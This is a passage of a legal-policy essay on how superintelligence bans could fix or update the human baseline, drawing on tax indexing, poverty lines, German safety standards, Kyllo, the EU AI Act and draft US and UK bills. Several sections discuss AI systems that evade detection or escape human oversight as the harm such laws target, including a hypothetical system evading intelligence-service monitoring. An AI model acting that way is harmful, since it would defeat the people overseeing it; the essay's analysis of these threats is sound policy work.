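The frozen weights keep the forecast's target fixed. With current weights, a task would lose much of its weight once AI had automated it, so the percentage could stall or fall even as AI improved. The system in the two-task example outperforms people only at task A, so it can do 80 per cent of the old basket but 20 per cent of the new one. If domains were weighted by work, a law against systems that exceed people "across most domains" would therefore prohibit this system under the old weights and allow it under the new ones.

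Davidson concedes in a footnote that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, because new ones keep appearing and AI will help to create them. He also expects the share that AI can perform to be hard to measure. His method keeps the weights at their 2020 values, but the amount of work each one represents can grow, because AI counts as having automated a task only when it produces more than everyone who was doing it. If people whose emails AI now writes spend the time they save on programming, AI has to do more programming before it can replace them all.

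An earlier draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, weighted tasks by their value in 2022 instead. The two years may give somewhat different weights, since the pandemic closed many businesses in 2020, but the difference is surely small compared with the forecast's other uncertainties. A forecaster can easily change the base year, but if a legislator changed it after a ban took effect, a borderline system could suddenly become illegal.

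### Sums of money in statutes

Most references that legislators have frozen or updated are sums of money. The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in common-law cases worth more than twenty dollars. Nobody has updated that sum, which would be several hundred dollars today if adjusted for inflation. This does little harm because other rules keep small cases out of the federal courts. Filing a civil case there costs about $400, and citizens of different states who sue each other under state law must usually have more than $75,000 at stake.

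An old figure matters more when people still have to act on it. Under rules that date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If the limit had kept pace with prices, it would now be about $80,000, so banks report many transactions whose equivalents would have been too small to report when the limit was set. The limit was still $10,000 on 15 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that he might raise it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The committee's chairman complained that a Treasury report on updating such thresholds was five years overdue. In July, members of both parties had already pressed for an increase, according to Roland (2026) in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*.

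The House Financial Services Committee's bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would order the Treasury to raise the limit to $30,000 and update it every five years. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would make the same increase for businesses other than banks, with updates based on the CPI. Neither bill would restore the purchasing power of the original $10,000, so each would set a new policy as well as correct for inflation. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the limit would lose about 14 per cent of its value in the five years between updates.

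Other laws update their figures every year. Companies must report mergers above a certain size in advance. Congress ties that size to the growth of the economy, and the Federal Trade Commission announces the new figures each winter. Federal income tax brackets have risen with inflation since 1985. Before then, a worker whose pay only kept up with prices could move into a higher bracket.

In 2017 Congress switched the tax brackets from the ordinary CPI to a chained version, which accounts for people buying cheaper substitutes when prices change and usually rises more slowly. If the ordinary index rose by 2.5 per cent a year and the chained one by 2.25 per cent, a bracket threshold of $100,000 would reach about $156,100 after twenty years instead of $163,900. People would pay the higher rate on more of their income, although Congress had not raised any rate. Social Security pensions, by contrast,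 still follow an unchained index. Changing the formula that updates a threshold can alter a law as much as changing the threshold itself, and voters are less likely to notice.

The chained index also depends on spending data that arrive late, so the Bureau publishes provisional figures and revises them. The tax code uses the figures available on a set date each year, and later revisions do not change that year's brackets. A regulator who updated a task basket from surveys of people's work would need a similar rule to give developers fair notice.

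The threshold for computing power is the superintelligence bills' nearest equivalent to an unindexed sum, because better algorithms weaken it much as inflation reduces the value of money. Davidson wrote in 2023 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling roughly once a year. At that rate, a system that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3 × 10^24 in 2031, which is below the thresholds in both American bills. Without their provisions for revision, the bills would gradually stop covering systems as capable as the ones they first applied to.

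A fixed human score doesn't lose its meaning in this way. A system that outperforms the archived answers from 2026 has shown the same ability whether it is tested in 2027 or 2040, though its lead over people living at the time will differ.

### Absolute and relative poverty lines

Poverty statistics distinguish between fixed and moving standards. The official American poverty line is absolute, meaning it represents a fixed standard of living. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, devised it in the early 1960s by tripling the cost of a cheap but adequate diet, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since adjusted the line for prices but not for rising living standards. The European Union uses a relative line. It counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income is below 60 per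 cent of the national median.

Suppose the median income is $40,000, the relative line is $24,000, and a family has an income of $23,000. If a recession reduces the median to $36,000, the line falls to $21,600 and the family is no longer poor, even though it can buy no more than before. Under an absolute line it would still be poor. This happened in Britain after the 2008 financial crisis, when relative poverty fell partly because middle incomes did.

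Absolute and relative poverty lines are both useful, because being unable to afford food is a different problem from falling behind everyone else. Similarly, a fixed-date baseline shows whether an AI system has reached a certain ability, while a moving baseline measures how far it exceeds what people can do at the time.

Orshansky's poverty line also shows how a fixed basket becomes outdated. American households now spend only about an eighth of their budgets on food, so her calculation would now multiply the cost of the diet by about eight instead of three. Since 2011 the Census Bureau has also published a second poverty measure that reflects more recent spending on necessities such as housing, but many benefit programs still use the official line to decide who qualifies. Publishing an updated comparison beside the legal one lets legislators see the gap grow without changing anyone's rights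 in the meantime.

### Forgetting to update and choosing not to

Nobody can tell from an old figure alone whether legislators meant to leave it unchanged. Since 1977 British law has required the personal allowance, the income on which people pay no tax, to rise with prices each year unless Parliament decides otherwise. In 2021 Parliament froze the allowance at £12,570, and governments have since extended the freeze. Ministers had to propose the freeze and members of Parliament had to vote for it, although critics call it a stealth tax.

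The American bank reporting limit stayed at $10,000 without any such vote. Treasury regulations set the figure, so officials could have raised it at any time without Congress. They didn't, and inflation cut its real value by about seven eighths. Some officials may have liked the extra reports, but they never had to defend a reduction of that size because it happened a few per cent at a time.

The two freezes are arithmetically the same, but the British rule requires someone to take responsibility for the change. That requirement is more useful when a reference moves slowly, as unassisted human ability probably does, because no single year's change is large enough to attract attention.

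The sponsors of the superintelligence bills seem to have forgotten to specify a reference date. This could have worse consequences than leaving a sum of money undated. Anyone can predict that judges will read "twenty dollars" literally, however outdated the sum is, but not how they will read an undated human baseline. Congress could settle the question by choosing, in the statute, either to fix the date or to require updates.

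## "State of the art" clauses and other legal references that update themselves

When a law refers to another text, legislators choose whether the reference points to a fixed version or updates with the text. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, for drafters of EU laws, calls a reference static if it means the text as it stood on a specific date, and dynamic if it always means the text as amended. References from one EU law to another are dynamic unless the drafter says otherwise. For references to laws from outside the Union, the guide recommends stating whether the reference is static or dynamic. A drafter can make a reference to a technical standard static by giving the standard's number and year.

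A static reference lets readers know exactly what the law requires, but the legislature may have to amend the law when the text it refers to changes. A dynamic reference avoids that work, but nobody can be sure what the law will require in ten years. A drafter can also give a static reference an end date. For example, one EU law required governments to use the second edition of the European accounting system in their deficit reports until September 1999.

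The guide also tells drafters to avoid circular references, in which two provisions refer to each other. A human baseline is circular in the same way if the people in it may use the system under test.

### Rolling and static tax codes

Most American states base their income taxes on the federal tax code, which saves people from calculating their income twice. The Tax Policy Center's *The OBBBA Is Here And States Are Making Some Big Choices* distinguishes rolling conformity, under which a state's code follows federal changes automatically, from static conformity, which ties it to the federal code as it stood on a set date. About half of the states use rolling conformity, according to an expert quoted in The Bond Buyer's *States weigh the cost of tax conformity*. CSG Midwest's *Conform or decouple?* (2026) lists Michigan and Illinois as rolling states and Ohio and Minnesota as static ones.

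The difference became important in July 2025, when Congress passed a large package of tax changes. In a simplified example, Congress might let companies deduct the full cost of a $1 million machine in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the cost evenly over five years. In a rolling state with a 5 per cent tax, the deduction would save a company $50,000 in the first year instead of $10,000, even though no state legislator had voted for the change. In a static state, the saving would stay at $10,000 until the legislature updated the date, and the company would need separate calculations for its state and federal returns.

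The legislature can decide whether a federal change applies under both systems, but Michigan needs a new law to reject the change and Ohio needs one to accept it. Ann Bollin, a Michigan state representative, told CSG Midwest that the legislature has a responsibility "to always be looking at that". *Nearly Four Months After OBBBA, States' Corporate Tax Conformity Patchwork Continues* (Burns and Cornett, 2025) names Maryland, Rhode Island and Virginia as states that reject certain changes in advance. Maryland automatically sets aside, for that tax year, a federal change that would alter state revenue by $5 million or more. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, prefers that states stay up to date and reject only the provisions they dislike.

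### The objection that self-updating laws delegate lawmaking

One objection to a state adopting future federal tax law is that it lets Congress write part of the state's tax code, although voters elected state legislators to do that. Courts in some states have accepted this objection. In 1959, New York's voters amended the state constitution to allow income tax laws to refer to federal law as it changes.

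The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in criminal law in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). A 1948 Act makes it a federal crime to do on federal land, such as a military base, what the surrounding state forbids at the time, unless Congress has already dealt with the matter. Prosecutors charged Sharpnack with sex crimes at an air force base under Texas provisions from 1950, after the Act. The Court held that Congress had itself decided to keep adopting state law and had not handed its power to Texas. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought Congress had let the states create federal crimes. When a state legalises conduct, that conduct also stops being a crime under the Act on federal land there. *Sharpnack* therefore supports a criminal law that loosens automatically, though an elected state legislature decides on each change.

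With a human baseline, a federal agency would more likely decide the figure. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the law gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties. The Court left open whether criminal laws require clearer guidance than others. A statute that ordered an annual test of a defined group of people and set the formula for calculating the baseline would leave an agency less discretion than the Attorney General had in *Touby*. A statute that let the agency choose the people, tools and tasks would be easier to challenge.

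An assisted baseline also gives private companies some influence over the law, because the threshold rises when they release better tools. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the rest of the industry. A developer could object on the same grounds to a threshold that depended on its rivals' products. The objection would probably fail in court, because a company that releases a tool isn't voting on a rule, and many laws depend on facts that businesses create, such as market prices. It is still a reason for Congress to hesitate.

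### Three German standards and the Kalkar reactor

German safety laws use three moving standards, which the Federal Constitutional Court ranked by strictness in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The table applies them to an invented factory that needs a safety valve. Most factories use valve A, and a few have successfully used a better one, B. New research shows that both fail at high temperatures, and that only C, which nobody has managed to build, would hold.

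| Standard | What an authority has to establish | Result for the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practising engineers accept | Valve A is enough |
| State of the art | What the best proven technology can do, even if few people use it | It needs valve B |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions current science shows to be necessary | No licence until someone builds valve C |

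The first standard is the easiest to check, but it lags behind new technology. The second lags less, but courts and agencies have a harder time establishing the facts, because engineers may disagree about a method that few have tried. German law reserves the third for activities as dangerous as nuclear power.

The case began when a farmer who owned land within a mile of a planned reactor at Kalkar sued to have its licence revoked. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of current science and technology. An administrative appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous reactor, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

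The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament must make the fundamental decisions itself, especially where they affect basic rights, and that parliament had done so by permitting nuclear power and requiring a licence. The court said parliament could leave the technical standard open because the risks depend on changing circumstances, and officials can adjust safety measures faster than legislators. The judges described the open wording as "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought rigid rules would set safety back. They also said parliament might have to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen developments called it into question.

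A supporter of a moving baseline could use the same reasoning. The legislature would decide to ban systems that are much more capable than people, and an agency would measure how capable people are. But the choice of whether those people may use AI affects which systems are banned. In the first section's example, a system scoring 80 is illegal under the unassisted baselines and lawful under the assisted ones. By the reasoning in *Kalkar*, the legislature should choose which tools the people being measured may use, and could leave the yearly measurement to the agency.

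*Kalkar* also concerned a licence, and the German constitution is stricter about crimes, which the law must define before anyone commits them. In 2016 the same court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules would be punishable. In 2020 it upheld a similar provision on food safety in which parliament had described the punishable conduct more precisely.

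### Data protection rules that require updates

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, both when they design a system and while they operate it. Article 32 requires them to keep personal data secure. Under both articles, organisations must take account of the state of the art, the cost of a measure and the risk to the people concerned.

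A hospital that chose good encryption in 2018 could later be in breach without changing its software, if attackers learn to break that encryption in an afternoon and a better method costs little. A tennis club with a list of members' names would not have to buy the most advanced security, because cost and risk also count.

The hospital is in a similar position to a developer whose model becomes illegal because people have lost skills. But the hospital can usually comply again by installing an update, whereas the developer would have to withdraw its model or make it less capable. The penalties also differ. Breaches of these two GDPR articles carry fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, while the Sanders-Casar bill provides for prison.

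### A moving standard with a date for each product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, including software. It keeps the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is normally the day the product went on the market, so later products are judged against more advanced knowledge. A manufacturer that keeps control of the product after that day, for instance by supplying software updates, must also take account of what scientists learn while it has control.

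For example, suppose a company sells a heater in 2027, and in 2031 researchers discover that its insulation gives off a toxic gas. The company can use the defence if nobody could have discovered this in 2027 and the company no longer controls the product. If the danger comes from software that the company still updates in 2031, the company cannot rely only on the state of knowledge in 2027. The directive also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

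EU countries can deny manufacturers this defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new laws for specific kinds of product if those laws are proportionate and serve a public interest.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the 1985 directive it replaces would continue to cover only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the text on 7 May 2026.

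A ban on superintelligence could give each system its own date too, by comparing it with the people living when its developer finished training it. The baseline would change only for new systems. In the earlier example, the 2027 model that scores 62 would stay lawful in 2031 unless its developer had trained it further, which would give it a later date.

### Two tests in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", and it identifies them mainly by their "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 of the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard changes as AI advances and does not depend on human ability.

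Read literally, the definition can release a model from the duties when its rivals improve. If the leading model scores 100 this year and a new one scores 150 next year, the first no longer matches the most advanced, though it can do as much damage as before. The plural "models" gives the Commission some room to count a group of leading models instead of only the best one. At least one model will always qualify, because the most advanced model matches itself.

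The other test is a fixed number. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from the same official copy, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. More models pass the threshold as companies train them on more computers. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) called the figure outdated and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

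The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it isn't clear whether that means raising or lowering it. The clause mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same abilities take fewer operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) instead says that updates should make the threshold "continue to single out the most advanced models", which is a reason to raise it, because the leading developers use more computing power each year.

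France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised a report that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the Commission had not committed to a change by April, and the Act's text of 27 July 2026 still had 10^25. A duty to update "when necessary", with no deadline or formula, can leave a number in place for years.

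### Privacy and devices in general public use

American privacy law has a standard that changes as people buy new technology. In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at his home in Oregon. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested that he was using powerful lamps. They used this evidence to get a search warrant and found the plants.

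In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that agents who scanned a home with a thermal imager had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which normally requires a warrant to search a home. The scan counted as a search because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

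Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion in Kyllo v. United States (2001) combines a fixed date with a moving test. He wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791, but his test depends on which devices the public uses now. As more devices come into public use, the test can protect less privacy than people had in 1791. Thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a court might decide that police can use them without a warrant, although nobody in 1791 could measure the heat of a neighbour's wall.

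Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his dissent that it was "somewhat perverse" for protection to disappear once a device becomes common, because the threat to privacy grows as more people own one. He also complained that the majority had not said how much use counts as general. The manufacturer had made nearly 1,000 imagers of the model the agents used and 4,000 to 5,000 of an earlier model, and anyone could rent one from half a dozen companies. Scalia replied that the general-use test came from an earlier case, in which police looked into a garden from an aeroplane, and that thermal imaging was clearly not routine. His rule also applied "at least where" a device was not in general use, so a later court could protect homes from common devices too.

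A ban that let people in the comparison group use "publicly available" AI would raise the same difficulties. A court would have to decide how many users a tool needs to count as public, and the ban would weaken as tools spread. But it would have a better justification than the rule in *Kyllo*, because AI tools can help a bank defend itself against a hacking system, while a neighbour's thermal camera does nothing to hide the heat from Kyllo's house.

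### Minimum and maximum standards

A duty to follow the state of the art sets a minimum level of safety, which rises as technology improves and makes the duty stricter. A ban on superintelligence sets a maximum level of ability, so if the law compares AI with people who use AI, better technology raises that maximum and loosens the ban.

If the best affordable filter blocks 90 of every 100 attacks on a company's network in 2026 and 99 in 2031, a company with a duty to keep up must cut the number that get through from ten in every 100 to one. Over the same five years, the moving assisted threshold in the first section's table rises from 82.5 to 104.5, which allows systems about 27 per cent more capable. The German judges accepted a moving standard because it would increase protection as knowledge advanced, so *Kalkar* gives little support to a moving standard that reduces it.

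Better tools help people cope with hacking much more than with new diseases. This weakens one possible defense of an assisted baseline, that people with better tools can cope with more capable systems. The judges in *Kalkar* also held that the more serious an accident would be, the less likely it must be before the state may license a reactor. On that principle, the worst dangers need a limit that does not rise as people's tools improve.

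An unassisted moving baseline fits *Kalkar* better, but only while people are losing skills.

### Criminal bans that have loosened over time

American obscenity law is a close precedent for a criminal ban that loosens without a new vote. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), whether material is obscene has depended partly on "contemporary community standards". As people get used to explicit films and magazines, sellers risk prosecution for fewer of them. This baseline moves with the attitudes of living people, and courts have applied it for decades. Obscene material does less harm once people get used to it, because offence to the community is a large part of the harm that the law addresses. But getting used to an AI system that can design a virus does not make the system any less dangerous.

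A ban can also fall because a technology spreads. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes. Massachusetts prosecuted Jaime Caetano for carrying a stun gun, and the state's highest court upheld her conviction partly because such weapons were not in common use in 1791. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2016 because the amendment also covers weapons invented after 1791. The Massachusetts court struck down the state's ban in 2018.

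Breyer, dissenting in *Heller*, warned that legislatures would have to ban any dangerous new weapon immediately, because they would lose the power to ban it once it became popular. An assisted baseline would likewise give AI developers a reason to release their tools early. But Massachusetts's stun-gun ban was struck down because of a constitutional right to bear arms, not because the state had designed it to loosen, and no court has recognised a right to build superintelligence.

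Export controls on computers are closer in subject. Selling a powerful computer abroad without a required licence can be a crime. American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia. Between 1996 and 2002, presidents raised that limit about 27-fold, from 7 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations a second, because ordinary computers had become faster and foreign customers could buy similar machines elsewhere. But a president had to approve each increase and, under a 1997 law, report it to Congress before it took effect. An assisted baseline that followed a formula would rise even if no official thought the increase was safe.

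An American court would therefore probably uphold a criminal ban with a rising threshold if Congress described the method clearly. A rising threshold also gives developers less reason to complain of inadequate notice than a falling one. The precedents give much weaker support for letting developers raise their own limit by releasing better tools. In *Sharpnack* a legislature controlled each change, and in export control a president did. The obscenity standard depends on the whole community rather than on the people it restricts.

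A rising threshold would also complicate trials. Suppose a developer builds a system scoring 90 in 2026, when the limit is 82.5, and comes to trial in 2031, when the limit has risen to 104.5. An American court would normally apply the limit from the time of the offence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however, entitles defendants to a lighter penalty introduced after the offence, and German criminal law generally applies the most lenient version of a law that changes before judgment. The developer could argue that the higher limit is such a change, and the prosecutor would reply that only the facts have changed. Unless the statute specified that the limit at the time of the offence applies, developers would have a reason to delay their trials.

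## Drafting rules that combine fixed and moving baselines

A legislature can freeze the human scores for a set number of years, or let an agency update them within limits. The five rules below do this in different ways. Their wording is illustrative, and "Schedule 1" is a table of human scores that the legislature enacts with the ban.

### Five rules

A frozen baseline with a sunset date keeps the old scores until the law expires, so legislators have to look at them again.

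For example, a statute could say, "No person may develop or deploy an AI system that scores more than 10 per cent above the 2026 unassisted human scores in Schedule 1, and this section expires on 31 December 2036."

Scheduled rebasing replaces the scores at regular intervals, but only if the legislature agrees.

A statute could say, "Every five years the Department shall test unassisted adults by the method in Schedule 2 and propose new scores. The proposed scores replace those in Schedule 1 if Congress approves them by joint resolution."

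A one-way rule lets the agency make the ban stricter without a vote, while leaving any loosening to the legislature.

> For example, a clause could read, "The Department may lower a score in Schedule 1 if its tests show that unassisted performance has fallen, but may not raise one."

A two-part test keeps the fixed scores and adds current ones, so the lower threshold always applies.

For example, a rule could read, "No person may develop or deploy an AI system that scores more than 10 per cent above either the scores in Schedule 1 or the Department's most recent scores for unassisted adults."

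The last rule compares AI with people who use older AI tools.

For example, a drafter could write, "The Department shall compare each system with adults using any AI tool that was lawfully on public sale at least two years before the test."

### The rules in five situations

Suppose that in 2026 people score 60 without AI and 70 with tools at least two years old. With a margin of 10 per cent, the ban applies above 66 under the four rules based on unassisted people, and above 77 under the lagged rule. Each situation changes one thing by 2031:

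- Better tools: people using two-year-old tools score 90, and people without AI still score 60.
- Deskilling: people score 54 without AI and 66 with tools, because they catch fewer of the tools' mistakes.
- Enhancement: people score 72 without AI and 80 with tools.
- Slow progress: the best AI system improves by 4 per cent a year, from 64 to 78, and people using two-year-old tools improve at the same rate, from 70 to 85.
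- Sudden jump: the best system still scores 64 in 2030, but a new one scores 150 in 2031. People's scores have not changed.

The table gives each threshold in 2031, on the assumption that the agency uses its powers and the legislature approves what it proposes.

| Rule | Better tools | Deskilling | Enhancement | Slow progress (system scores 78) | Sudden jump (system scores 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
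| Frozen until 2036 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66: prohibited | 66: prohibited |
| Scheduled rebasing | 66 | 59.4 | 79.2 | 66: prohibited | 66: prohibited |
| One-way | 66 | 59.4 | 66 | 66: prohibited | 66: prohibited |
| Two-part | 66 | 59.4 | 66 | 66: prohibited | 66: prohibited |
| Assisted with a two-year lag | 99 | 72.6 | 88 | 93.7: lawful | 77: prohibited |

All five rules prohibit the system that scores 150. If progress is slow, at 4 per cent a year, the lagged rule never applies because growth is below its limit of 4.9 per cent a year. In that case, the other four rules prohibit the best system from 2027, when its score reaches 66.6.

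Agreement about the sudden jump offers limited reassurance, because testers need a system to test. A developer that expected a score of 65 and got 150 would already have built the system the law forbids. Tests during training would help if the score rose gradually, but otherwise the authorities could use a human baseline only to identify which system to destroy.

The one-way rule and the two-part test give the same thresholds in the table, but the thresholds would differ if people recovered their skills. If unassisted scores fell to 54 in 2031 and returned to 60 by 2036, the threshold would go back to 66 under the two-part test but stay at 59.4 under the one-way rule until Congress raised it.

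### The cost of a sunset date

A sunset date is risky because the law expires if the legislature does nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Opponents of a superintelligence ban would likewise only have to prevent a renewal vote, which is much easier than winning one.

A drafter could make the scores, rather than the ban, expire and provide a stricter fallback. For instance, if Congress had not adopted new scores by the end of 2036, the margin could drop from 10 per cent to zero, which would lower the threshold from 66 to 60. Developers would then have as much reason as anyone to want a vote. But a fallback that is too strict could outlaw useful systems only because Congress had not found time to vote.

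An event can also end a legal restriction. Stan reports that the Sanders-Casar bill's pause on advanced AI would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This avoids an arbitrary date but lets whoever controls hiring influence how long the pause lasts.

### Political pressure on the agency

Scheduled rebasing gives developers a reason to lobby the agency every five years, and they would not need to ask openly for a higher threshold. Suppose adults in general score 60 and university graduates score 66. An agency that recruited mostly graduates, perhaps because they were easier to find, would raise the threshold from 66 to nearly 72.6 without changing the formula. The statute should therefore specify how the agency chooses test takers, how much time they get and what resources they may use, and let the agency update only the scores.

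Requiring legislative approval protects against a captured agency but brings back the problem of delay. Under S. 2938, a new computing threshold takes effect only if Congress approves it, so the old one stays in force if Congress does nothing. If a human baseline worked the same way and people were losing skills at the rate in the first section's example, the official threshold would be 6.6 points too high after five years, and the error would keep growing until Congress approved a new one.

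Congress used the opposite default to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, which went ahead once the president approved it unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress never did so in four rounds between 1991 and 2005. Members could not trade one base for another, and under the same rule they could not trade a higher score in mathematics for a lower one in law. However, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has had to pass a law to overrule an agency and cannot give one chamber a veto. A president who liked a loose threshold could therefore veto the rejection, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

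### Mistakes that only go one way

American law already has a one-way rule for household appliances, which lets the Department of Energy tighten efficiency standards but not weaken them. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30 per cent. The Bush administration tried to reduce the increase to 20 per cent, but in 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stricter standard, even though the government had tried to change it before it took effect.

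That helps protect against lobbying, but it could also make officials reluctant to tighten a superintelligence ban, since they could not undo a mistake. Some mistakes are almost certain because each test uses a sample of people. If people's true average score stays at 60 and each year's sample average has a standard error of 1 point, the lowest of ten annual results would be about 58.5 on average. An agency that lowered the threshold after each new low would mistakenly bring it down from 66 to about 64.3.

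This problem affects the two-part test much less, because the test uses only the latest result. Its threshold would average about 65.6, and the error would not build up over the years. A one-way rule can avoid most of the problem by requiring two successive results, each at least two standard errors below the current score, before it lowers the score. If people had not changed, the chance of this in a given pair of years would be about one in 2,000.

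### Harmless older systems

Any rule that lowers the threshold when people lose skills can make an old system illegal, even if its owner, such as a hospital, has used it safely for years. In the deskilling column, the 2027 model that scores 62 would be lawful under a frozen baseline but prohibited under rebasing, the one-way rule and the two-part test.

A drafter could apply each new threshold only to systems that finish training after the agency publishes it. This would borrow the idea of a date for each product from European liability law. The hospital could then keep its model, but a rival could not build an identical one in 2031. Established companies would gain an advantage, and all developers would have a reason to finish training before an expected cut in the threshold. Manufacturers similarly increased production while Congress was debating the 1994 rifle ban, which exempted weapons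 that people already owned.

The exemption also assumes that an old system is still harmless, which may be wrong if people have lost the skills they need to supervise it. A better exemption would cover only old systems that pass a separate danger test, although the hospital would then have to pay for it.

### Keeping the lagged rule workable

The lagged rule captures fewer old systems, because its threshold usually rises. Its main weakness is that AI could reach any level of ability without meeting the definition, if progress is slow enough. Testers would also need access to old tools. Companies often withdraw models after a year or two, so a tester in 2031 might find that nobody still offers the tools of 2029. The statute would have to make developers deposit a working copy of every model they sell.

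The word "lawfully" in the illustration also prevents a theft from making a system legal. If someone stole the system scoring 150 and posted it online, everyone could soon use it. Without that word, people could use the stolen system in the test two years later, score 150, and raise the threshold to 165, above the system's score.

### The British bill and definitions by effect

A legislature can avoid test scores by defining superintelligence through the harm it could do. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, which means a legislator proposed it without the government. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign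 group* (2026) notes that such bills rarely become law and that legislators often use them to raise awareness. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers would not support this bill but were considering narrower national security measures.

ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition from the bill as introduced, which has "capability" instead of "capabilities". This makes no practical difference, since the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes.

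This definition has advantages over a human baseline. It needs no task basket or margin, it would allow a system that is brilliant at mathematics but harmless, and it addresses loss of control directly.

The definition covers a system only if the damage comes from the system's power to defeat or evade the authorities. If a system only explained to a terrorist how to make a virus, the damage would come from the virus and the terrorist, so the system might fall outside the definition. The draft deals with such weapons in a separate list of dangerous skills.

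### Why the British definition still moves

The British definition compares AI with four groups of people, whose ability to resist AI depends on their training, numbers and tools. The definition sets no date for any of these, so it contains a moving assisted baseline, even though it mentions no test scores.

Suppose the intelligence services run a hundred simulated attacks in 2027, and a system evades detection in 40. By 2031 they have bought better monitoring software, and the same system evades detection in only four of a hundred. The system could "circumvent" the services in 2027, but a court might well decide that it no longer can. If a later government cancelled the software contract to save money, the system could become illegal again. The draft does not specify how often a system must succeed, so the court would also have to choose a threshold.

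Sobel also seems to think of the danger in relative terms. He called the "gap between these threats and our preparedness" untenable, in a remark that ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reprints from The Telegraph. Better preparation would narrow that gap, so there is a good case for the law to take preparation into account. But the government would then control the baseline through its own budget, and a developer that sold software to the police could affect the baseline by withdrawing its product.

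Sobel has also backed the amendment, which would define superintelligence as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definition names no authorities, but whether a system can escape oversight still depends on who oversees it and what tools they have.

A drafter could fix the baseline in the British definition by referring to the authorities "as equipped on 1 January 2027". Testers in 2037 would then need a working copy of the 2027 defences and a record of how officers had used them, much of which would be secret. The current version has a similar problem, since a developer cannot know whether its system could defeat the intelligence services without knowing their weaknesses.

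The May draft gives individuals a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This would protect someone whose system became illegal because of a secret cut to police equipment. Without the defence, that person could face a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and each further day of an activity counts as a continuing offence.

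### The American test of disempowerment

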